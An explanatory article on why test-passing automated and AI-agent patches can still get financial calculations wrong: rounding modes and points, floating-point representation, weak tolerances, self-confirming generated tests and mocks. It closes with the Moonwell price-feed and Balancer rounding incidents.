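# Rounding and Financial-Calculation Errors in Automatically Generated Patches That Pass Their Tests

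## How patches are generated and tested, and how programs handle money

Automated program repair uses software to correct faults in other software. A repair tool produces a patch, a change to the faulty program's source code that should remove the fault. Early tools made small mechanical edits. Current ones are mostly AI coding agents, which connect a large language model (a model that generates text and code) to tools for searching a codebase, editing files and running commands. Developers and researchers judge patches mainly by running tests, which can miss errors in code that handles money. For example, a patch can pass every test and still round a tax amount the wrong way.

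### The repair loop

Suppose a shop sells three items at 1.50 each and adds 7% tax, but its invoicing program mistakenly taxes only the first item. A customer complains, and someone files a bug report.

Older repair tools needed a failing test to start from. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) lists their three phases as locating the suspicious code, generating candidate patches and validating them against the tests. Current systems can start from a bug report written in ordinary prose. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, therefore adds two steps before these three: interpreting the report, which may be vague or incomplete, and collecting the relevant parts of the codebase.

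For the invoice, the agent might read the report, search the code for "tax" and edit the function that computes it to cover every line. It then runs the project's tests. If one fails, the error message is added to the model's input, and the agent revises its edit and runs the tests again. Once they pass, it submits the patch, typically as a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers can merge or refuse.

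Some systems follow these steps in a fixed order, while others let the model choose its next action. Chen and colleagues note that many of the best systems combine the two approaches. Either way, test results help determine the final patch. Often no test for the new fault exists, so the system writes one. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, point out that if the system misread the bug report when it wrote the patch, its test can repeat the same mistake. They also insist that once a test's result has guided a revision, that test no longer counts as unseen evidence about the finished patch.

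### Plausible and correct patches

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result, and a test suite is a collection of tests. Regression tests check that behaviour that worked before the patch still works after it. A reproduction test fails on the faulty program and should pass once the fault is fixed.

Tests became the measure of success because they are automatic, repeatable and take few resources to run. GenProg, an early repair tool, also steered its search by the number of tests that a candidate passed, so the same suite was used both to find patches and to evaluate them. Tests remained the measure of success in the AI era. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a good benchmark needs tasks that are hard to do but easy to check, and that coding tasks fit because unit tests, which exercise small pieces of a program, can verify the answers.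 They collected 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task pairs a real issue report with the project developers' own fix, known as the reference fix, and the tests that came with it.

Each task has at least one test that must go from failing to passing to show that the reported problem is fixed. In 40% of tasks there are two or more such tests, and in the other 60% there is only one. A median of 51 further tests check that older functionality still works. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that one failing test of either kind makes the whole attempt a failure. Nothing outside the tests can make an attempt fail. The public leaderboards built on the benchmark rank entries by "% Resolved", and *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counted 178 entries on two of them.

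A "resolved" patch is plausible, meaning that it passes every test in a given suite. A correct patch meets the requirement on all valid inputs, tested or not. A plausible but wrong patch passes the given tests but violates the requirement. Researchers also call it an overfitting patch, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but does poorly on new data.

Every test also needs a test oracle, which is whatever determines the correct output. The oracle may be a number that a developer typed into the test, a written rule, another program or a person. If a test expects 0.32 in tax on the shop's invoice, that figure came from the oracle, and running the test cannot show whether it is right. Researchers often use the reference fix as the oracle and count a patch as correct if it behaves the same way. This is convenient, but the developers may have made choices that nobody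 required, such as leaving a library's default rounding in place. A correct patch can also be written differently from theirs, and Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their text from the developers' own.

Researchers did not firmly distinguish plausible patches from correct ones until 2015. Before then, they seldom used correctness as a criterion and mostly reported how many patches passed all the tests, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020). In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches of three tools. The developers of GenProg had reported fixing 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of those 55, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the test inputs,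 because some of the acceptance checks tested only whether the program finished with exit code 0, the usual signal for "no error". Qi and colleagues found a correct GenProg patch for only 2 of the 105 defects. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. They then built a tool that could only delete functionality, and it found plausible patches for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18.

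In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the gap in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, using 998 faulty versions of small student programs. They used one test suite to produce each patch and a second, independent suite to grade it. The median GenProg patch passed all of the first suite, by definition, and 75% of the second. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and neither of the two tools tested did significantly better than the students, so the weakness lies in judging patches by an incomplete suite as well as in the tools. These percentages come from tools of that generation and cannot be used as error rates for today's agents.

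### How programs store amounts

Most programming languages store fractional numbers by default in binary floating point, as a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two. A fraction can be stored exactly this way only if its denominator, in lowest terms, is a power of two. One tenth cannot, because ten has a factor of five. Of the hundred cent amounts from 0.00 to 0.99, only 0.00, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 have exact binary representations.

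A computer stores 0.10 as the nearest fraction it can, 3602879701896397 / 2^55. According to the Python documentation's *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, the exact value begins 0.100000000000000005551 and runs to 55 decimal places. Python displays 0.1 because it rounds the output. The error is at most about one part in 2^53 for each operation, which is harmless for most purposes. But adding three stored tenths does not give the stored value of 0.3, so a test for equality between the two fails.

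The error matters most near a rounding boundary. In *JavaScript Rounding Errors (in Financial Applications)*, Robin Wieruch, a developer who built an invoicing system in JavaScript, reports that multiplying 1.255 by 100 gave 125.49999999999999, which rounds to 125 and so produced 1.25 instead of the expected 1.26. The same code correctly rounded 2.255 to 2.26. A common remedy is to add a very small constant, about 2.2 × 10^-16, before rounding. This fixed 1.255 but not 10.075, which still came out as 10.07. Neighbouring floating-point numbers near 10 are about 1.8 × 10^-15 apart, so adding the constant has no effect there. This remedy would have passed a test suite containing only 1.255 and 2.255.

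One of the two standard ways to avoid binary rounding errors is to use a decimal type, which stores digits in base ten, so 0.10 is exactly 0.10 and three of them add up to exactly 0.30. According to the Python documentation for *decimal*, this type is preferred in accounting because accounts must balance exactly. A decimal built from the text "3.14" is exact, but one built from the floating-point number 3.14 copies the binary error and begins 3.140000000000000124. A patch that wraps an existing floating-point variable in a decimal type therefore preserves the error it was supposed to remove.

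The other way is to store amounts as whole numbers of minor units, the smallest units in which a currency amount is recorded. A price of 1.50 becomes the integer 150, in cents. Adding, subtracting and multiplying by a whole quantity are then exact, provided the numbers stay within the range of the type. Tax, discounts, interest and division can still require rounding. Seven per cent of 150 cents, for example, is 10.5 cents, which isn't a whole number of cents. Decimal types and integers both remove representation error, but they don't determine how a program should round.

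### Rounding

A rounding mode is the rule for choosing the rounded value. A tie is a value exactly halfway between two minor units, such as 10.5 cents. Half-up and half-even both round to the nearest cent and differ only on ties, which half-up rounds away from zero and half-even rounds to the neighbour whose last digit is even. Truncation rounds towards zero by dropping the extra digits. Directed rounding always goes the same way along the number line, either up (ceiling) or down (floor), even when the other neighbour is nearer.

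| Exact value | Half-up | Half-even | Truncation | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.102 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.105 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.108 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.115 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| −0.105 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| −0.108 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

Half-up and half-even rounding agree even on some ties, such as 0.115, where the even neighbour is also the upper one. Truncation and floor agree on every positive amount but can differ on negative ones, which in an invoicing program are refunds and credit notes. In Python, integer division takes the floor, so −7 // 4 gives −2, while the same operation on decimals truncates and gives −1.

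Half-even rounding is also called "banker's rounding". Half-up adds half a cent to every positive tie, so a million ties would add 5,000.00 to the total, whereas half-even rounds roughly half of them up and half down. Android Developers' *RoundingMode*, the reference page for Java's rounding modes on Android, describes half-even as the mode that minimises cumulative error over repeated calculations. Half-even is also the default in Python's decimal module, so a patch that never mentions a rounding mode may still use it.

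The same rounding name can mean different things in different libraries. In Python and Java, half-up rounds ties away from zero, as in the table. In currency.js, the library that Wieruch adopted after the trouble with 1.255, half-up rounded ties towards the larger number. An invoice for 10.075 became 10.08, but its cancellation became −10.07 when it should have been −10.08. Cancellations were rare, so the one-cent error did not show up immediately. Wieruch switched to a library with half-even rounding, which gives 10.08 and −10.08. Rounding ties away from zero would have been equally symmetrical. Wieruch also had to correct several invoices and tell the customers.

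Besides the rounding mode, someone has to choose the rounding point, the step where the calculation rounds. On the shop's invoice, the tax is exactly 0.105 on each line and exactly 0.315 on the whole 4.50.

| Rounding mode | Round each line, then add | Add, then round once |
|---|---|---|
| Half-up | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Half-even | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Truncation | 0.30 | 0.31 |

This small invoice therefore has four possible tax amounts, all calculated from the correct prices and rate. If the shop's rule is to round only the total, half-up, the correct tax is 0.32. If an agent fixes the missing tax by adding up rounded line amounts, the shop will charge 0.33. The agent cannot determine the rule from the bug report, which covers only the missing tax on two lines. The rule has to come from a contract, an accounting policy or the law.

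Rounding can also make the result depend on the order of operations. Suppose the shop gives 10% off a single 1.50 item, charges 7% tax, and rounds half up at each step. Taking the discount first leaves 1.35, on which the tax is 0.0945, rounded to 0.09. Computing the tax first gives 0.105, rounded to 0.11, and taking 10% off that leaves 0.099, which rounds to 0.10. Without the intermediate rounding, both orders give 0.0945. Whole-number arithmetic can produce larger errors because integer division discards the remainder immediately. Two lines of code that look like the same formula to someone checking a patch can then give different results. For example, 150 × 7 ÷ 100 gives 10 cents, but 150 ÷ 100 × 7 gives 7.

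None of these mistakes stops the program. A division by zero or a missing file raises an error, usually with a line number. A tax of 0.33 instead of 0.32 has two decimals, the right sign and a believable size, so the rest of the system will print, store and charge it. Programs often fail by producing wrong output. When Smith and colleagues ran their tests on the faulty student programs, 8,469 of the 8,884 failures were incorrect output, and only 76 were segmentation faults, which are crashes caused by illegal memory access. The tests detected the incorrect outputs because they included the correct output for each input.

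Java has a rounding mode called UNNECESSARY that raises an error whenever a result is not exact, and Python's decimal module has a setting that does the same. Both are useful where no rounding should occur, such as when adding amounts already in whole cents. But they raise an error for every inexact result, whether the rounding is right or wrong, so they don't help with the tax on this invoice, which has to be rounded at some point.

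## How a wrong calculation passes every test

### One test and four patches

A customer complains that an invoicing program shows tax with three decimals: 0.104 on a single item of 1.04 at 10%. The program multiplies each line's net amount by the tax rate, adds the results and never rounds. A developer writes a test for the bug:

```python
CENT = Decimal("0.01")
RATE = Decimal("0.1")

def tax(lines):                  # one or more net amounts
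    return sum(x * RATE for x in lines)

def test_tax_in_whole_cents():
    assert tax([Decimal("1.04")]) == Decimal("0.10")
```

The test fails, because 0.104 is not 0.10. A repair agent can make it pass by replacing the return line with any of these four:

```python
# line half-up
return sum((x * RATE).quantize(CENT, ROUND_HALF_UP) for x in lines)
# line half-even
return sum((x * RATE).quantize(CENT, ROUND_HALF_EVEN) for x in lines)
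# total half-up
return sum(x * RATE for x in lines).quantize(CENT, ROUND_HALF_UP)
# total truncated
return sum(x * RATE for x in lines).quantize(CENT, ROUND_DOWN)
```

The `quantize` method, which the Python documentation recommends for monetary amounts, rounds a decimal to a fixed number of places. An agent that calls it on each line without naming a rounding mode gets the default, half-even rounding, and so produces the line half-even patch.

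The shop's rule is to round once per invoice, half-up. Only the total half-up patch follows it. The other three are plausible but wrong.

| Net amounts on the invoice | Exact tax | Line half-up | Line half-even | Total half-up (correct) | Total truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.104 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.05 | 0.105 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1.04, 1.04 | 0.208 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
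| 1.05, 1.05, 1.05 | 0.315 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The four patches give four different amounts on an invoice with three lines of 1.05. A single line of 1.05 would have exposed two of the three wrong patches. No single-line invoice can expose the other, the line half-up patch, because rounding the only line is the same as rounding the invoice. Entering the original 1.04 item twice would have exposed all three, but the developer had no particular reason to do that because the complaint was about the number of decimals.

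### Convenient inputs

People tend to choose test amounts that are easy to check by hand, and on most such amounts a wrong formula gives the same result as the right one. How often the results match depends on the error. With a 10% tax, truncation gives the wrong tax whenever the amount in cents ends in a digit from 5 to 9, which is half of all amounts. The test uses 1.04, which ends in 4, so truncation gives the correct tax and the test passes.

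Confusing half-up with half-even is harder to detect, because the two differ only on ties. The tax on a net amount of *n* cents at *r* per cent is *nr*/100 cents, which is a tie exactly when *nr* leaves a remainder of 50 on division by 100. At 10%, one amount in ten produces a tie, because *n* must end in 5. At 19%, only one in a hundred does, because *n* must end in 50, as in 1.50 or 2.50. At 20% there are no ties, because no multiple of 20 ends in 50. For any whole-number rate, if the greatest common divisor *g* of *r* and 100 divides 50, the share of amounts that produce a tie is *g*/100. Otherwise there are no ties.

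Half-up and half-even also agree on half of all ties, so they give different tax for one amount in twenty at 10% and one in two hundred at 19%. At 19%, ten random amounts have about a 5% chance of including one where the two methods differ, and a hundred have about a 39% chance. But real prices are not random. At 19%, a single item priced at 4.99 or 9.99 never produces a tie, while one priced at 1.50 does. A shop charging 20% could run half-even code for years without an incorrect invoice, and the first errors would appear after the rate changed.

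Tests for specialised numerical software can also miss rounding errors. *Construction and Performance Evaluation of an Arbitrary-Precision Floating-Point Arithmetic Environment on CUDA* (2026) describes a fault in the division routine of MPFR, a library for high-precision arithmetic. The routine rounds wrongly only when the exact quotient lies halfway between two representable numbers, and only at certain precisions. When 189 million divisions were checked against integer arithmetic, 200,638 were wrong, all of them at these midpoints. MPFR's own test suite passes with or without the fault.

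Test inputs can hide an error through their type as well as their size. Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair*, examined a bug in a Java library that converts user-typed text into a number. The correct fix returns a whole-number type for text without a decimal point and a decimal type otherwise. The relevant test used only 4.5, so a generated patch that always returned the decimal type passed.

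Thresholds create rare inputs too. *Ironproof* (Blain, 2026) uses the example of a simplified income tax in which one rate applies to the whole income: 12% up to and including 47,150, 22% up to 100,525, 24% up to 191,950 and 32% above that. The original program is in COBOL, an old language still common in banks and government agencies. Blain wrote a faulty Python translation by hand, replacing "less than or equal" with "less than" at each threshold.

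| Income | Tax with "less than or equal" | Tax with "less than" |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 75,000 | 16,500 | 16,500 |
| 150,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| 191,950 | 46,068 | 61,424 |
| 250,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

Both programs check the thresholds from the lowest up and use the rate of the first condition that holds. At an income of 191,950, the original applies 24% because the income is less than or equal to the third threshold. The translation requires the income to be strictly less than the threshold, so it moves on to the last case and applies 32%, which overstates the tax by 15,356. The results also differ at 47,150, where the translation gives 10,373 instead of 5,658, and at 100,525, where it gives 24,126 instead of 22,115.50. Among the 20 million whole-cent incomes up to 200,000, only these three expose the error.

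Tests can reach full line coverage and still miss these errors. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, and teams often use it to judge whether they have tested enough. The four ordinary incomes in the table execute every line of the faulty program. They also make each condition come out both true and false, so branch coverage, a stricter measure, is 100% too. But none of the four incomes is exactly on a threshold. Each invoice patch replaces a single line with no branches, so the one test on 1.04 covers it completely.

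Coverage records which code ran, but not how that code would behave with other values or whether anyone checked its output. Wu and colleagues note that a test can execute a changed statement without checking the behaviour that the change affects. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found a strong correlation between coverage and bug detection for tests generated from correct code, but not for tests generated from faulty code, which is the situation after a wrong patch.

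### Tolerances as wide as the error

Because binary floating point makes exact comparison unreliable, many tests accept any result close enough to the expected one. A developer who has learned this habit might test the three-line invoice like this:

```python
assert tax([Decimal("1.05")] * 3) == approx(
    Decimal("0.32"), abs=Decimal("0.01"))
```

The input is well chosen and the expected value is right. But `approx`, a function in the Python testing tool pytest, accepts a difference equal to the tolerance, so 0.31 and 0.33 both pass. Only the line half-even patch, which gives 0.30, fails.

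Without an explicit tolerance, `approx` allows a relative difference of one part in a million, even for exact decimals. This catches a one-cent error on a small invoice, but once the expected amount reaches 10,000.00, the permitted difference is a whole cent and the same assertion passes. With a relative tolerance of one in a thousand, a one-cent error passes from 10.00 upwards, and a total of a million can be off by 1,000.

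A test can also apply a looser tolerance than the one written in its code. Unless the developer sets an absolute tolerance, `approx` accepts any difference up to 10^-12, however small the expected value. *sft-wick* (2026), which describes a physics package, reports that this default had weakened 22 checks in earlier releases and that two could not fail at all. The developers confirmed the two affected behaviours by other means and found no wrong results. The default is harmless for amounts in cents, but some cryptocurrencies record amounts to 18 decimals, where it permits an error of a million minor units even when the relative tolerance is zero.

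*Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) searched the histories of 11 GPU code libraries and estimated that developers loosened test tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. Those libraries use low-precision arithmetic, in which small differences are normal, so the ratio may not hold for financial code. But developers of financial code face a similar temptation, since widening the tolerance is the quickest way to make a test pass when it fails by one cent.

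An especially weak test checks only that a result is positive, so it accepts a price that is thousands of times too low. Rekt's *Moonwell* describes such a check in the tests of a cryptocurrency lending platform that lost money to a wrong price.

### Expected values from the wrong source

An exact comparison on a revealing input still fails to catch the error if the expected value is wrong. One way to get a wrong value is to run the faulty program and copy its output. Suppose the line half-up patch has entered the code, and someone asks a tool to generate more tests. The tool tries three lines of 1.05, observes 0.33 and writes:

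```python
assert tax([Decimal("1.05")] * 3) == Decimal("0.33")
```

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call this a fault-enforcing test, meaning one that passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code. They attribute such tests to how generators handle failures. When a developer's new test fails, the developer investigates whether the code or the test is wrong, but a generator treats the code as correct and repairs or discards the test. A test expecting the correct 0.32 would therefore never enter the suite, while the test expecting 0.33 enters it and raises the test count and coverage.

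When someone notices the overcharge and tries to fix it, the correct patch, which rounds the total half up, fails a regression test, while a patch that preserves 0.33 passes. An agent that revises its work until every test passes will tend towards the wrong answer, and a human reviewer has to work out whether the program or the test is wrong. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that language models write more tests that expect faulty results when they see the faulty code than when they see the fixed version.

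Expected values copied from a program's old output still help preserve behaviour that was right, but they do harm where that output contained the rounding bug. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added generated tests to an older repair tool. The tool then introduced fewer new faults in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but incomplete fixes became more complete in only two cases and less complete in two others.

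A test can also repeat the program's calculation instead of storing its result:

```python
expected = sum((x * RATE).quantize(CENT, ROUND_HALF_UP) for x in lines)
assert tax(lines) == expected
```

The line half-up patch passes this test on every possible invoice, so running it on a million random ones adds no evidence. *Arya Forge* (2026), which audits a system for producing financial training data, found the same pattern. The system marked a numerical case as "independently verified" after repeating the same computation on it, so any bug that gave the same wrong answer twice passed. The revised version calculates the answers in a separate module. For a loan of *P* repaid in *n* monthly instalments at a monthly interest rate *i*, it finds the instalment by dividing *P* by the sum of the discount factors (1 + *i*)^-*t* for *t* from 1 to *n*. A coding error in the original calculator no longer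 affects both results, but a misunderstanding of the loan's terms built into both calculations still would.

### Tests by the model that misread the rule

A test can agree with a wrong patch without copying its output if the same misunderstanding produces both. Suppose an agent takes "tax in whole cents" to mean that each line's tax must be in whole cents, and writes the line half-up patch. It then calculates the test's expected value by hand, without running the program. 10% of 1.05 is 0.105, which rounds to 0.11, so the tax on three such lines is 0.33. The arithmetic is correct, and the patch passes the test because both round each line.

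*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, an engineering term for parts that fail together because they share a cause. The code and the tests can agree with each other while both contradict the specification. Having a second agent do the testing helps only if that agent does not pick up the first one's interpretation, for example from its code or explanation. Two agents built on the same model may also share habits from training, so they can independently misread the specification in the same way. It is not yet known how much of the problem using a different model would remove.

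The 0.33 test is also a reproduction test, because it fails on the unpatched program, which returns 0.315, and passes with the line half-up patch. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of how language models misunderstand bugs, calls such a test an overfitting test case if it also fails on the developers' fix, as this one does. Another category covers assertions too weak to tell the faulty behaviour from the repaired one. For the invoice, an example would be a test that the tax has exactly two decimals, which directly addresses the customer's complaint but passes with all four patches.

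An agent can read the rule correctly and still leave the tests too weak to catch a later mistake. If it submits only the 1.04 test with the patch that rounds the total half-up, the program is correct, but no test checks where the rounding happens. Someone who later tidies the code and moves the rounding inside the sum will see every test pass.

### Stand-ins for the real price source

Invoicing programs get prices, tax rates and exchange rates from databases or other services. Tests often replace these with a mock, a stand-in that returns a fixed answer, because the real service may be slow, unavailable or different from one day to the next. The developer chooses the answer:

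```python
prices = Mock()
prices.get.return_value = Decimal("1.05")
```

If the real service returns prices in whole cents, it sends 105 instead of 1.05. The total half-up patch then calculates a tax of 31.50 on three items, although it gives the correct 0.32 in the test. Someone would probably notice a tax about a hundred times too high, but a smaller error is harder to spot. If the real prices already include tax, three items at 1.05 contain 0.29 in tax (3.15 × 10/110, rounded), and the program adds another 0.32. Neither case involves a rounding mistake, and no further test against the same mock can reveal the problem.

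Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, note that a test with mocks is reliable only while the mocks match the real implementation, which may change after the test is written. They analysed more than 1.2 million commits, or recorded code changes, from 2025. Coding agents added mocks in 36% of the commits in which they changed tests, compared with 26% for other test commits. The study detected mocks mainly from names in the code, such as "mock", "stub" and "fake", and did not measure how many mocks hid a fault. The agents may have worked on code with more external services, but the difference is still a reason to check which parts of an agent's passing tests used real data.

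### Single steps and sequences

A program can also pass a test for each step and still fail when the steps run in sequence. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from a Java library that runs commands on remote computers. One method escaped special characters, marking them so that the computer would treat them as ordinary text. A second method listed the characters that the rest of the program still had to escape. A developer changed the first method to escape the percent sign too, but did not change the second. The percent sign stayed on the list, so the program escaped it twice.

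Rounding twice has a similar effect. Suppose the invoicing program had shown three decimals because an earlier step rounded half-up to three places, and a patch then adds a second step that rounds to two. At 10%, the tax on a whole-cent amount never has more than three decimals, so the first step changes nothing and every test at that rate passes. At 19%, the tax on 0.34 is 0.0646. The first step correctly rounds this to 0.065, and the second correctly rounds 0.065 to 0.07, but rounding 0.0646 directly to cents gives 0.06.

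Errors too small to matter in one step can also add up. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, therefore requires full precision in intermediate calculations unless the quantity is naturally whole, or a contract or the task instructions call for rounding. On an invoice with 1,000 lines of 1.05, the exact tax is 105.00. The patch that rounds each line half-up computes 110.00, and the one that rounds each line half-even computes 100.00. Half-even rounding errors cancel out over a mixture of ties, but here every line is the same tie, so every error goes in the same direction. A test with one line could show an error of at most half a cent.

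Even the correct patch can produce a wrong total across several transactions. A customer buys three items at 1.05 each on one invoice and pays 0.32 in tax. The customer then returns the items one at a time, and the program issues a credit note for each. Each note rounds the tax from 0.105 to 0.11, so the shop refunds 0.33 in tax. Separate tests of the invoice and a credit note both pass, but the shop has refunded a cent it never received. To catch this, a test would have to run the purchase and all three returns, then compare the totals.

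### Rules that no test or document states

The shop's rule covers invoices but does not specify whether a credit note should be rounded on its own or based on the original sale. More tests will not settle that, because nobody has decided what the correct result is. The invoice rule appears in neither the complaint nor the test, and an agent might not find it even by searching the whole codebase.

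*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes how a patch can follow the request, match the style of the surrounding code and pass the tests, yet break a business rule that nobody has written into the project's code or documents. The fault goes unnoticed until someone who knows the business looks at the patch. Patches that apply different policies can also produce the same expected output, as the four invoice patches do on 1.04, and the expected value of 0.10 does not show which policy the test's author had in mind.

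An agent cannot infer the shop's rounding rule from general good practice. If it applied the full-precision principle from *MBABench-2.0*, it would round only the total, which is correct for this shop. But if a customer's contract required rounding on each line, the correct tax would be 0.33 instead of 0.32, and the bug report and its test would be the same. Even if the shop's accountant notices the 0.33, explains the rule in a chat message and gets the code corrected, the rule may remain only in that message. The next agent to work on the function can then submit the line half-up patch again, and it will pass the 1.04 test again.

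## Cases from financial software: Moonwell and Balancer

The wrong patches for the shop's invoice cost a cent or two. Two cryptocurrency systems, Moonwell in February 2026 and Balancer in November 2025, lost far more to calculation errors that developers, reviewers and auditors had missed. Both systems consist of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The code and the transactions are public, so outsiders could reconstruct both errors in detail.

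### Moonwell: a missing multiplication

Moonwell is a lending protocol, a set of smart contracts through which people deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another. It needs a price for the collateral, but a smart contract cannot look one up. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that every computer on the network must be able to repeat the calculation, and an outside source might give different answers at different times. A price feed, which developers call an oracle (unrelated to a test oracle), solves this by writing the price to the blockchain. If the collateral no longer covers a loan by a sufficient margin, anyone may liquidate the loan, which means repaying part of the debt and taking collateral of about the same value.

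The error affected cbETH, a token that represents ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) held through the exchange Coinbase to earn rewards. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether because the rewards accumulate. Its dollar price is that ratio multiplied by the dollar price of ether. Ether's price was about $1,964 if the other reported figures are right.

| | Calculation | Price of one cbETH |
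|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.12 ether × $1,964 per ether | about $2,200 |
| Deployed | 1.12 ether, read as dollars | $1.12 |

On 15 February 2026, an update switched Moonwell's markets to new price-feed contracts. For cbETH, the new configuration supplied the ratio but left out the multiplication. Moonwell's incident report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, confirms the cause and both prices.

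The update had gone through several checks. A Moonwell developer submitted it as pull request 578, and some of its commits named the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. According to Rekt, GitHub's AI tool Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers then approved the change, and Moonwell's token holders approved it with 99.1% of the votes cast. DL News reports that a Moonwell engineer said the code had also passed an audit by the security firm Halborn. It is unclear from that statement whether Halborn's auditors examined the cbETH configuration or only the contracts that used it.

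The project had automated tests too. One was the check, mentioned earlier, that a price is greater than zero. It was written to catch negative prices, and $1.12 passes it. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy pointed out that there was "no test case for price sanity", meaning no test that the price was believable. The reported price fell by 99.95% when the update took effect, so even a test that allowed the price to halve would have caught the error. Ohtamaa argued that automated integration tests, which run several parts of a system together, catch errors of this kind whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

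Reading the code was a less reliable way to find the fault, because both the ratio and the dollar price are valid numbers, and $1.12 appears only when someone runs the new configuration with real data. Units analysis addresses this kind of fault by tracking whether a number is a ratio or a dollar amount.

Suppose a borrower had deposited one cbETH, worth $2,200, and borrowed $1,000. At the wrong price, and ignoring fees and bonuses, a liquidator could repay $1.12 of the loan and take the cbETH. The borrower would still owe $998.88, with no collateral behind the debt and little reason to repay it. Lenders call such a loan bad debt. Some users also deposited a little collateral and borrowed cbETH itself, receiving a token worth $2,200 for every $1.12 they were allowed to borrow.

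Automated liquidation programs began taking collateral in the same block of transactions in which the update took effect. Within four minutes Anthias Labs, the firm that manages Moonwell's risk, noticed the price and cut the limit on cbETH borrowing to 0.01. That restricted new loans, but liquidations of existing ones continued. Moonwell's rules required a five-day vote and waiting period before it could correct the feed. Such a delay gives users time to object to a harmful change before it takes effect, but here it held up the repair of a change that was already in effect.

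Liquidators took a total of 1,096 cbETH, worth about $1,230 at the reported price. The bad debt came to $1,779,044.83 across eleven currencies. Of this, $1,033,393 was in cbETH, and most of the rest was in ether and the dollar-linked token USDC.

MEXC reports that Moonwell's recovery proposal put borrowers' losses, a separate figure, at about $2.68 million net across roughly 181 people. Moonwell proposed to repay about $310,000 immediately and the remaining $2.37 million over 12 months from future income. The Cryptonomist (2026) notes that the plan needed another vote by token holders and would set a precedent for similar failures later.

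Harrison (2026), in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, counts four losses at Moonwell between October 2025 and August 2026, all related to prices but with more than one cause. In August 2026 an attacker bought large amounts of a thinly traded token to push up its market price, then borrowed almost $9 million against it. Correct arithmetic does not prevent such a loss, because the market price itself is misleading. In November 2025 Moonwell was left with $3.7 million in bad debt a day after an attack on Balancer disrupted the price of another token that Moonwell accepted.

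### Balancer: rounding in the wrong direction

Balancer is a cryptocurrency exchange on which users trade with pools of tokens rather than with each other. A formula determines how much of one token a user must pay into a pool to take out a given amount of another. The fault was in the second version of the software, Balancer v2.

When a user asks for a fixed amount, the program multiplies it by a scaling factor, which puts different tokens on a common scale, and then calculates the payment. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the program should have rounded the scaled amount up, because rounding should favour the pool over the user. The program rounded it down instead, so it calculated the payment for slightly less than the user would receive. It correctly rounded the final payment up, but it had calculated that payment from an amount that was too small.

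The size of the error depends on the size of the trade. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work for the security firm OpenZeppelin, give a scaling factor of about 1.058132 from one of the attacker's transactions. Applied to amounts in a token's smallest unit, it produces these results:

| Amount requested | Exact scaled amount | Rounded down (Balancer) | Rounded up (correct) | Share lost by rounding down |
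|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.988 | 17 | 18 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 52.907 | 52 | 53 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,058.132 | 1,058 | 1,059 | 0.01% |
| 17,000,000 | 17,988,250.948 | 17,988,250 | 17,988,251 | 0.000005% |

Half-up rounding, the shop's rule, would also have been wrong. It gives the correct result in three of the four rows but rounds 1,058.132 down to 1,058.

The smallest unit of ether is 10^-18 of an ether, so even 17 million units are worth far less than a cent. Ordinary trades are much larger, so nobody would notice the error on them. The attackers found a way to reduce a pool's balances to tiny amounts, where the error was a large share of each trade, and to repeat the error many times.

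In a comment beside the rounding code, Balancer's developers acknowledged that some amounts should be rounded up and others down, but described the impact of rounding them all the same way as "expected to be minimal". In an earlier version of the comment, they also wrote that no rounding error could occur unless someone replaced the function that supplied the scaling factor. That was true of the original pools, whose scaling factors only adjusted for different numbers of decimal places. Multiplying a whole number by a factor such as 10^12 leaves no fraction to round.

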